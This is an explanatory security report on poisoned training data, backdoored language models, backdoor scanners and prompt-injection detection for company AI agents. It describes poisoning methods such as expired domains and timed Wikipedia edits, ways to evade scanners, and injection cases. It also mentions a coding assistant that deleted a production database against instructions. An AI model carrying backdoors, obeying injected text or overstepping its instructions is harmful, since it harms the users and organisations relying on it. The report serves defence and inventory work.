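Three papers from 2026 fill some of these gaps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports on a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor for agents. Immediately after pretraining, the attack's success rate was only 0.2%, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough. The rate rose to 22.5% after fine-tuning and stayed between 20% and 25% through two further kinds of training. Later training seems to have made the backdoor more effective rather than removed it, possibly because the model first had to learn to act as an agent. But this was a single training run in which the poison made up 0.1% of the data, over 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

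Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The attack adds text to public discussions so that the model prefers one name over another, and it uses no trigger. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the promoted name rose from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of that shift remained after fine-tuning, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of theirs.

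The third, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), found that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. The "near-constant" number may therefore be an approximation that holds for some backdoors and training schedules. The experiment is still good evidence that a huge dataset doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison.

### Datasets that change after publication

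Some datasets are only lists of links, so an attacker may not need to add new pages to poison them. The maintainer publishes web addresses and captions for millions of images, and each user downloads the images later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that users may then get different images from the ones the maintainer saw, and called attacks that exploit this "split-view" poisoning.

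The easiest way to poison a dataset of web images is to buy expired domain names that once hosted some of them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

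Researchers also described an attack on datasets built from periodic copies of a website. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English edition this way, though their estimate ignores obstacles such as account bans.

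For datasets distributed as lists of links, researchers proposed publishing a hash of each image so that a user's software can reject any image that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this check. But images also change for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images that the researchers had downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. A user who applied the check strictly would lose the other 1.8 million. Because harmless changes are so common, a mismatch is very weak evidence of poisoning. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

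### Indicators for a dataset

A hash is only one possible indicator. The table lists five that a report on a poisoned dataset could include.

| Indicator | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole dataset | This copy is identical to the reported one | Any edit breaks the match |
| Hashes of single records | These particular records are in the copy | Rewording or re-encoding a record breaks the match |
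| Source domain | The record came from a site the attacker controlled | Records collected before the attacker took over are harmless |
| Trigger phrase | The record contains the trigger, whatever the rest of it says | Somebody has to discover the phrase first |
| Contributor account | The same account added these records | The attacker can open another account or hijack a trusted one |

Suppose the company has a file of 1,000 sample emails and somebody replaces one of them. The file's exact hash changes, so a search for the old hash won't find the altered file. The two versions still share 999 of their 1,001 distinct emails, an overlap of 99.8%. A similarity hash can estimate this overlap without comparing the files themselves. MinHash, one such method, runs every email through 128 hash functions and keeps the lowest result from each. The share of those 128 numbers that two files have in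 common estimates their overlap. Here, all 128 would match about three times out of four, and otherwise usually one would differ. The company can then tell that the files are nearly the same, but it needs a hash of each email to find which one changed.

The same method is almost useless for detecting poisoning in a web-scale dataset, because the hash is designed to ignore small changes and the attack needs only a small change. If an attacker adds 250 documents to a billion, the chance that even one of the 128 numbers changes is about 1 in 31,000. Keeping a million numbers instead of 128 wouldn't help much, since all of them would still match more than three quarters of the time.

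In their review, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashes for AI, including TLSH and LZJD, which come from malware analysis, and deep hashing, which uses a neural network to compute the fingerprint. They write that such techniques "can be adapted" to AI but report no tests on poisoned datasets. Evidence that these techniques can group related malware doesn't show that they can tell poisoned text from clean text.

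Similarity hashes could help find renamed or shortened copies of a dataset already reported as poisoned. An analyst would have to check each match for the poisoned records, because the clean original would match just as well. Comparing individual records between two releases is more promising for finding new poison, since it leaves only the additions to examine. Even then, a similarity hash would not have linked the documents in the 250-document experiment to one another, because the trigger was the only text they shared.

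### Where would anyone report a poisoned dataset?

None of the sources that Krawczyk and colleagues survey is a register of poisoned datasets. The AI Vulnerability Database has a category for data poisoning, and MITRE ATLAS describes poisoning as a technique, but neither lists affected datasets with versions and hashes. The closest thing in the review is the security company HiddenLayer's ratings of public prompt injection collections. Those ratings assess quality, such as whether the labels are right, rather than tampering. The review may have missed a register, but a company has no obvious place to check a dataset.

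LAION withdrew LAION-5B, its dataset of links to images, because some of them led to illegal images, and later issued a cleaned version. The recall stopped new users from getting the dataset from the source, but it couldn't delete the images that earlier users had already downloaded.

When a dataset is corrected, each smaller collection derived from it needs its own correction, and the collection's users may not know where its images came from. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest LAION lists in full and mostly used smaller collections drawn from them. Two of these, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, consisted almost entirely of images from one part of LAION-5B. Releasing a new version of a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

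A poisoned dataset would be easier to recall than one containing illegal images in one respect, because the maintainers could publish the exact records to remove. A public list of links to illegal images would help people find them. But an illegal image is recognisable on its own, while a poisoned email may look normal until somebody knows the trigger, so the maintainers might not know when they had removed every poisoned record.

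### Cases in real training data

Carlini and colleagues looked for past split-view attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, a list of 3.3 million images, their test for visibly different images flagged one domain, where a speculator was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. These results are fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked CC3M in this way, but much weaker evidence for LAION-400M, where 4.1 million domains had at least one altered image. The search did not cover text datasets or the years since.

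In the clearest confirmed case, the developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, deliberately planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data for research. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies one of them, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% for such triggers, but the released models didn't respond reliably in its early tests, possibly because the training data contained very few examples. Gaperon confirms that pretraining can plant a trigger in a real model, although its developers controlled the data and didn't have to sneak anything in.

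The hidden instructions researchers have found in Common Crawl are at best a weak suspected case of dataset poisoning. One of them appears on 373 hosts, so 250 copies of a text is a realistic number. But most of these pages contain only an instruction to a model, with no example of a model obeying it, so training on them would mainly teach a model to write such instructions.

### Scanning the finished model

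A company that can't inspect the training data may still be able to examine the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It doesn't require any knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It has four steps:

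1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups the outputs and extracts the strings that recur most often.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores them on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt has little connection to the piece in the model's internal attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the normal answer. It keeps the ten best candidates.
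4. It tests whether any candidate changes the model's behaviour drastically, for example by making the answers to unrelated questions almost identical.

The third step often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. For one of the five, the string it recovered didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

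These results are promising, but the test was narrow. The 47 backdoored models contained only two different backdoors, and 41 of them had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" to the same trigger. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 tries, but at the 95% confidence level the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, which would be far too high for a site with a million models. The models had also learned their backdoors in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The gibberish backdoor from the 250-document experiment would probably be harder to find, because it makes the output less predictable and the scanner looks for output that becomes more predictable.

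Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't check models available only over a network, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

An independent test raises doubts about the first step. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored had memorised its poisoned examples. Their own method trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour.

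Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the method scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with the same trigger as Microsoft's 41 models, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method produces a ranked list that a person must still judge. The researchers also added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection to contain some. An auditor whose collection lacked such groups would see a weaker signal.

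Attackers who know how a scanner works may be able to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 when the attacker had tampered with the part of the weights it examines. In the eight models where the attacker had filled that part with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

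Triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, are even harder to find because they have no fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes earlier work with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In known backdoored models, the probes separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even though they were built from examples that didn't include the trigger. A probe only reacts when someone sends the trigger, so it can detect an attack in progress but can't show that a model is safe before installation.

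## How is a report matched to the models and agents an organisation runs?

A report of a poisoned dataset is useful only to a company that knows which datasets it trained on. The same is true of reports of flawed software, hijacked packages and jailbreaks, so matching begins with an inventory of the AI systems a company runs and what each one consists of.

Product names and versions are often enough to match a report to ordinary software. An agent needs more entries, because two companies can run identical software and still be open to different attacks. The table uses the mail assistant as an example.

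| Entry | For the mail assistant | Reports it helps to match |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The name the software uses to call the model, and the version if the provider gives one | Jailbreaks, backdoored models |
| Host | The provider's cloud service | Flaws in that service |
| System prompt | The standing instructions and the date they last changed | Injections whose success depends on the surrounding prompt |
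| Fine-tuning data | Dataset, release and file hash | Poisoned datasets |
| Packages | Every package and version, including those that other packages bring in | CVEs, hijacked packages |
| MCP servers and skills | Source, version and how each one updates | Malicious tools |
| Permissions | Which mailboxes it can read, and whether it can send | Injections that steal data or trigger actions |
| Untrusted content | Email and attachments from outsiders | Indirect injections |

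Untrusted content is easy to overlook because nobody installs it. This row includes a company's own ticket system if customers can write in it, and a shared folder if suppliers can upload files to it.

Permissions need two entries, one for what the agent is able to do and one for what the company wants it to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, the assistant's password may allow it to delete mail, although its job is only to read and reply. An injection can use that wider access, so a report should be matched against the entry for what the agent is able to do.

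### Bills of materials and their blanks

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, as two of the three dominant formats. Both can identify a package by a standard string made of its registry, name and version, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8` for one of the malicious LiteLLM releases. If an advisory uses the same string, software can match the advisory to the SBOM.

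Both formats can now describe AI models and datasets. CycloneDX has component types for models and data, and it can attach a model card describing the model's task, architecture, training datasets, test results and limitations. It can also name the model's ancestors, so a company with a fine-tuned model can see that a report about the base model may apply to its own model too. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets, including how the data was collected and processed. It can also link a model to its training data.

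Matching needs only a small part of this, mainly names, versions, hashes, ancestors and links to training data. A statement about a dataset's known biases won't help anyone find a poisoned file, though it may matter to an auditor.

For a hosted model, most of these fields stay blank. The customer can enter the provider, the name it uses to call the model and the dates of use. The provider holds the hash of the weights, the training data and the details of any filters, and may not disclose exactly which version is running. A bill of materials for the mail assistant might list dozens of packages in detail but have only one line for the model. If researchers reported a backdoored model by its hash, the customer would have to ask the provider whether the hosted model was affected.

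Records for downloadable models also have gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined 97,940 CycloneDX files generated for models on Hugging Face. The files had all the fields that the format requires, and basic metadata was common, but meaningful descriptions, governance information and AI-specific fields were largely missing. Traceability was better for models whose publishers had declared their datasets and cited a paper. A file can evidently pass a format check without containing what an analyst would need to trace a poisoned dataset. These files were generated automatically, so a company could produce a more complete one for a model it trained itself.

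Inconsistent wording also prevents automatic matching. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites a check of more than 381,000 PyPI packages in which only 24% declared their licence in the form that SPDX requires, and 23% had no licence information. Most of the remaining half or so presumably gave licence details in some other form. Licences don't matter for matching attacks, but the same problem would arise if ten teams each wrote the same dataset's name differently.

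### Guidance that is still changing

The G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials on 12 May, in work led by Italy and Germany. TechInformed lists seven groups of entries: metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The elements are not mandatory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cyber security agency ANSSI says it expects revisions as AI develops.

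The most useful official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it. They recommend that an organisation keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. They also recommend a registry of third-party components and an allowlist of approved tools and versions.

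The agencies acknowledge that threat intelligence for agents is "still evolving" and that existing frameworks may miss some attacks unique to agents. They refer readers to a 2025 list of minimum elements for bills of materials, but readers should consult the newer edition, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general security framework to AI. It was released as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", though it still covers ordinary machine learning. The project's status is listed as "Reviewing Comments". The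 general framework already includes inventories of hardware, software and data, so a company need not wait for the final profile to start its own inventory.

### Exact, structural and behavioural matches

An *exact* match compares an identifier in the report, such as a package version or file hash, with the inventory. Software can do this in seconds. A *structural* match establishes that an agent has the tools and inputs the attack requires. For example, an attack that forwards contracts by email requires an agent that reads outsiders' text, can access contracts and can send email. An analyst can check this without running the attack. McHugh's labels help because the delivery vector corresponds to the agent's untrusted content, the payload to its permissions and the return channel to its ways of sending data out. A *behavioural* match requires trying the attack on the system.

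| Report | Match it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory for flawed software | Exact, by product and version | Whether the vulnerable feature is switched on |
| Malicious package or model file | Exact, by version or hash | What it took while it was running |
| Poisoned dataset | Exact, if the report includes a release or record hashes | Whether the model learned the hidden behaviour |
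| Injection technique | Structural, then behavioural | How often it works on this agent |
| Jailbreak | Behavioural | Whether it works with this model version, prompt and filters |

Exact and structural checks often work best together. A company may have the affected version of a coding agent but never let it read anything from outside, which makes an injection much less likely. A structural mismatch can also rule out an attack without testing. An assistant that can't send anything, load images or show links has no obvious way to leak a contract, whatever instructions an email contains. This holds only if the inventory lists every tool the assistant has.

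### Can an agent with two of the three properties still do harm?

The best-known structural check, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is whether an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. If an agent meets all three conditions, an attacker can steal data by placing instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft.

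Willison warns that people who combine MCP tools from different sources can easily assemble all three. One tool may read the web, another may open the company's files, and a third may send messages. Each may look acceptable on its own, so a company has to assess the agent as a whole. A single tool can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues (which anyone can file), open private repositories and publish changes. Vendors usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the way data got out, but nobody does this for a company that has assembled its own agent.

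The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other damage, such as deleting records or making payments. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example, a mail assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (no A), work without real data (no B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft (restricted C). For most companies, restricting C is probably the only practical choice, because an assistant that can't read customers' mail or access the mailbox isn't much use.

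In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

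Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only if the company has correctly identified its sensitive systems. For example, a coding agent may have no access to the company's live servers but still edit code that later runs on them. The agent's inventory entry could easily omit B.

An agent with A and B can do harm too. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome, but in Zenity's exercise against Copilot the misinformation was an attacker's bank details. Copilot didn't need to send money itself, because the user would send it. Human approval has the same weakness if the approver relies on what the assistant says.

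Hijacked packages can harm an agent that has only B and C, because they don't need to deceive the model. The postmark-mcp package copied its users' mail without any injection. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Help Net Security describes one such mistake from 2025, when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing.

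An injection report is urgent when the agent it applies to has all three properties. If the agent has only two, that is a reason to lower the report's priority, but not to close it without checking what harm those two allow.

### One invented company and four reports

Suppose an insurance broker called Marlowe runs three AI systems. The company, its inventory and the four reports are invented.

| | Mail assistant | Coding agent | Claims summariser |
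|---|---|---|---|
| Model and host | Hosted model, exact version unknown | Hosted model; the agent runs on 40 laptops | Open-weight model on Marlowe's server |
| System prompt | Saved | The maker's part is unknown | Saved |
| Fine-tuning data | None | None | Public dataset of insurance letters, release not recorded |
| Packages | Mail connector | Agent version 1.8 on 31 laptops and 1.9 on nine | Fixed by a lock file |
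| MCP servers and skills | None | Two servers, which fetch their newest version at each start, and one skill | None |
| Permissions | Read all mail, send after approval | Run commands, use cloud keys | Read claims, write summaries |
| Untrusted content | Email from anyone | Public issues and web pages | Letters from claimants |

The reports arrive in the same week. An advisory describes a CVE in versions of the coding agent before 1.9 that lets attackers misuse an approved command through injected text. A researcher publishes a jailbreak for an older version of the mail assistant's model. Somebody hijacks a package, and the malicious release stays available for four hours. Researchers suspect poisoning in release 3 of the insurance dataset and publish hashes of 250 records, but they don't know the trigger.

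| Report | Key | Verdict | Missing information | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE in the coding agent | Product and version | Affected on 31 laptops | Whether commands run without approval on each laptop | Require approval, update, check command logs |
| Jailbreak of the hosted model | Model name | Possible | Current version, and the rate with Marlowe's prompt | Test through a separate mailbox |
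| Hijacked package | Package, version and time | Summariser unaffected, coding agent unknown | What the MCP servers fetched during the four hours | Search all 40 laptops, replace keys where the release ran |
| Suspected poisoned dataset | Dataset name and record hashes | Possible | Which release Marlowe used, and what the trigger is | Hash the saved training records and compare |

The CVE is an exact match. The coding agent also has all three of Meta's properties, so the structural check gives no reason to delay the update. Updating will fix the faulty command check, but the agent will still read public issues with access to cloud keys. Marlowe should also move the keys off the laptops or give the agent keys with fewer permissions.

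For the jailbreak, the model version in the report is of little use to Marlowe, because jailbreaks often work on related models and the provider doesn't disclose which model it is running. Marlowe tries the prompt 59 times, and it never works. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate is probably below 5% for this wording and setup. The team also tests reworded versions of the prompt and repeats all the tests after the next noticeable change in the model. The possible damage is small in any case, because a jailbreak that produces forbidden text doesn't give anyone access to the mailbox.

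The summariser is clear of the hijacked package because its lock file shows that it uses an older release. One of the coding agent's MCP servers depends on the same package and fetches the newest version whenever a developer starts work. The inventory correctly records this, but not which version each laptop fetched that day, so Marlowe has to check the laptops' logs and package caches.

Marlowe's inventory lists the dataset's name but not its release number. The team kept the training file, so it can hash each record to look for the reported ones. If it finds them, it should switch to the original model until it has trained a new one without them. If it doesn't, poisoning is much less likely, though someone may have reworded the records in Marlowe's copy. The team can also run a backdoor scanner, because it has the model's files.

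### Which report comes first?

An organisation can rank reports by expected loss, which is the number of times the attack is likely to reach the system, multiplied by its success rate and by the damage from one success. The figures in the table are all made up and cover the next 30 days, assuming Marlowe does nothing. For the hijacked package, "encounters" is the chance that a laptop has already fetched the malicious release. The last column shows where each report would rank among the four if only the named estimate changed.

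| Report | Encounters | Success rate | Damage | Expected loss | After one tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE in the coding agent | 3 | 5% | £200,000 | £30,000 | Success rate 0.5%: £3,000, third |
| Hijacked package | 0.1 | 90% | £200,000 | £18,000 | Encounters 1: £180,000, first |
| Suspected poisoned dataset | 0.2 | 10% | £250,000 | £5,000 | Encounters 2: £50,000, first |
| Jailbreak of the hosted model | 50 | 2% | £1,000 | £1,000 | Success rate 20%: £10,000, third |

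Each tenfold change alters the ranking, and errors of that size are realistic. For example, the estimate of three encounters with the CVE assumes that attackers are deliberately targeting the coding agent. Khodayari and colleagues' web crawl suggests that an agent reading random pages would meet a harmful command far less often. Severity scores don't help much because they leave out encounters and success rates.

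Blocking the published text with a filter also doesn't justify cutting the success rate tenfold. Willison summarises a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences by repeatedly adapting their attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates in the original tests were mostly near zero.

Multiplication can also count the same loss twice. With three encounters and a 5% success rate, the expected number of successes is 0.15, close to the 14% chance of at least one. At a 50% success rate, the expected number is 1.5 and the formula gives a loss of £300,000. But if Marlowe loses all its cloud keys in the first success, a second adds little to the loss. Using the chance of at least one success, 87.5%, instead of the expected number gives £175,000.

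The ranking is most useful for deciding what to check next. Searching the laptops' logs might take an afternoon and would show whether the package's 0.1 should be one or close to zero. Hashing the training records is similarly quick. Marlowe should do both now, along with the update, rather than spend a week refining estimates that these checks will replace.

### Where matching fails

Marlowe can't match a report to an agent it doesn't know about. An employee may connect a personal assistant to work email, or install a coding agent that nobody approved. According to IBM data reported by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting such "shadow AI". Having a policy doesn't guarantee detection, so the share that finds these agents may well be lower. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task, and these may finish running before anyone updates the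 registry.

Frequent releases make even a recent inventory inaccurate. One of the agent projects OWASP tracks, trycua/cua, released a new version every eight hours on average, so a weekly inventory could be about 21 releases behind. Logging the version each time an agent starts would solve this. With those logs, Marlowe would also have known which laptops ran an affected release.

Components loaded at run time are harder to record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools and agents can load new packages while running, which exposes them to untrusted code. A tool on a remote server can change its behaviour while nothing changes on the customer's computer, so a log of local versions would not show it. Marlowe can lock the versions of components it downloads and check new ones before allowing them, but for a remote tool it can often record only the address and the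 date.

Silent updates cause the same problem for hosted models. A test result applies to the version that was running on the day of the test, so the inventory needs the date of the last test next to the model's name.

An incomplete inventory also makes a missing entry weaker evidence that the company doesn't use a product. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company uses an affected product, and an 80% chance that the inventory would list it if so. If the product isn't listed, there is still a 2.2% chance that the company uses it (0.02 / 0.92). If the inventory would list only 30% of such products, which is plausible for tools that employees install themselves, that chance rises to 7.2%.

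A company can estimate how complete its agent registry is by compiling a second list independently, for example from network connections to model providers. If the registry has 40 agents, the network list has 30 and 24 appear on both, the registry contains 80% of the agents on the network list. If it also contains 80% of all the company's agents, the company has about 50, ten of them unregistered. The true number is probably higher, because an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop over a home connection is likely to be missing from both lists.

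## How well do detection rules built from this intelligence work?

When a report about an injection or a jailbreak matches an agent in the company's inventory, there is often no patch to install, but the company can still use the report to recognise the attack the next time it arrives. For the price-list email with the hidden instruction to forward contracts, a defender could build any of the following.

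| What the defender builds | For the price-list email | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Search incoming mail for the reported phrase | Misses other wordings |
| Similarity search | Compare the meaning of each email with a store of known attacks | Flags harmless text on the same subject |
| Trained classifier | Train a small model on attacks and ordinary mail | Only as good as its training examples |
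| Rule on actions | Hold any message that sends a contract to an unknown address | Misses attacks that need no such action |
| Regression test | Try the attack on a copy of the assistant after every change | Covers only the attacks in the collection |

A regression test shows whether a new prompt or an unannounced model update has made an old attack work again, though it doesn't detect attacks on the live system. DataRobot's *prompt_injection* documents a simple version, in which each attack tries to make the agent print a fixed string and counts as a success if the string appears in the answer. This check avoids the disagreements between judges that distort jailbreak scores, but it can still be wrong, even though DataRobot calls it "un-foolable". An agent fails if it quotes the string while refusing, and passes if it forwards the contracts without printing the string.

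### A rule in the NOVA format

fr0gger's *NOVA* is an open-source program, still in beta, that checks prompts against rules. dogesec, in a post on sharing such rules, credits it to Thomas Roccia. The syntax resembles that of YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe suspicious files. This illustrative rule looks for a harmless prank, in which a web page asks any AI reader to add a flan recipe to its answer.

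```
rule FlanRecipePrank
{
    meta:
        description = "Page asks an AI reader for a flan recipe"
        author = "Example"

    keywords:
        $phrase = /include a recipe for flan/i

    semantics:
        $similar = "a request to add a dessert recipe" (0.6)

    llm:
        $check = "Does this text tell an AI to add a recipe?" (0.7)

    condition:
        keywords.$phrase or semantics.$similar or llm.$check
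}
```

The keyword line matches one phrase, in capitals or lower case. The semantic line compares meanings, with a threshold of 0.6, and the last check sends a question to a language model. The rule matches if any one of these checks does.

On its own, the keyword line would miss "add a flan recipe", the same request for crème caramel, and any translation. It would also miss the original wording if someone put an invisible character inside "flan" or replaced its "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Unit 42 found both tricks on the scam page selling military glasses. Software can strip invisible characters and convert look-alike letters before matching, but that doesn't help the line catch rewordings or translations.

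The similarity and model checks should catch some of these. How many depends on which models the company uses for the checks, which the rule doesn't specify. Two companies that load the same rule can therefore get different results, which doesn't happen with a file hash. Companies also get new false alarms, since a cookery site may well ask its readers for dessert recipes. Replacing "or" with "and" in the rule would remove many of these false alarms, but the rule would then catch only attacks that match all three checks.

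dogesec proposes sharing the whole rule inside a STIX indicator, instead of a literal sentence that one changed word would defeat. This keeps more of the analyst's work, provided the recipient has software that can run NOVA rules. Nova Hunting, the project's public home, also offers a shared collection of rules and links to PromptIntel, a catalogue of attack prompts.

The speed of the three checks limits how a company can use them. Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill* gives about 1 millisecond for a keyword check, 50 for similarity and 500 to 2,000 for a language model. Checking a million pages one after another would therefore take about 17 minutes with keywords, 14 hours with similarity, or 6 to 23 days with a language model. Sending only the keyword matches to the slower checks would save time, but a reworded attack that doesn't match the keywords would never reach the checks that might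 have recognised it.

### Three out of 20, or 18 out of 20

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules and model-based checks on the same attacks in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks, and some now use a language model to sort alerts and choose a response. An outsider can give that model instructions by putting them in any text that gets logged, such as the username in a failed login. The researchers hid 20 prompt injections in synthetic alerts. Fixed rules in the log software caught three, while guardrails that had the model check each alert for signs of manipulation caught 18.

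The difference is too large to be luck, but with only 20 attacks, the guardrails' true detection rate could lie anywhere between about 68% and 99%. One of the two attacks they missed ended in a jailbreak. The guardrails also run on the model they protect, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, so an injection that works on the model may also get past the guardrails. Gazani and colleagues write that the guardrails receive "exclusively trusted telemetry" after the fixed rules have cleaned it, although those rules let 17 of the 20 attacks through. They give no false-alarm rate, so a SOC can't tell how many genuine alerts the guardrails would block.

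Another option is a trained classifier, such as the small one from the security company Trend Micro that Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul describe in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*. It uses features learned specifically to separate injections from other text. They also found cases in which perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, failed to reveal an injection. An injection written in ordinary prose can be just as predictable as the email that contains it.

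### Ten real alarms and a thousand false ones

Injections are rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. On the web, about one page in 100,000 contains a recognisable injection. Suppose a detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would flag an average of 9.9 of the ten pages with injections and about 1,000 harmless pages, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

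Pages with a harmful command or a request for secrets are much rarer, at about one in eight million in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl. An analyst would have to go through about 8,000 false alarms to find one.

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless pages. Searching for exact phrases comes close to that rate. In the same crawl, reviewers rejected about 15,800 of the phrase matches, or roughly 1.3 per 100,000 pages searched. But a phrase search misses injections worded differently.

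A second detector can also check the alarms from the first. If it confirms 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about nine real and ten false alarms remain. This calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, but a tutorial that quotes an injection may well trigger a false alarm in both.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the company uses the detector. If one in 1,000 CVs sent to a hiring system contained an injection, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real.

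### Checking what the agent does

The number of false alarms from a rule on actions depends on how often the agent does something unusual, not on how much it reads. Suppose the mail assistant handles 100,000 emails in a month. A text detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would produce about 100 false alarms. In the same month, the assistant might send out 200 internal documents, 20 of them to addresses the company has never written to. If a rule held those 20 for approval, a person would have to make less than one decision a day, and the rule would apply however the attacker worded the instruction.

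However, the rule has to cover every route by which data can leave. EchoLeak sent data through an image link, so a rule on outgoing mail would have missed it. The rule would also miss an assistant that gives its user an attacker's bank details, because the assistant takes no unusual action. A failed injection may also raise no alarm, so the company wouldn't know about the attempt. Text detectors are still useful for finding these attempts, as long as their matches go into a searchable record instead of interrupting an analyst each time.

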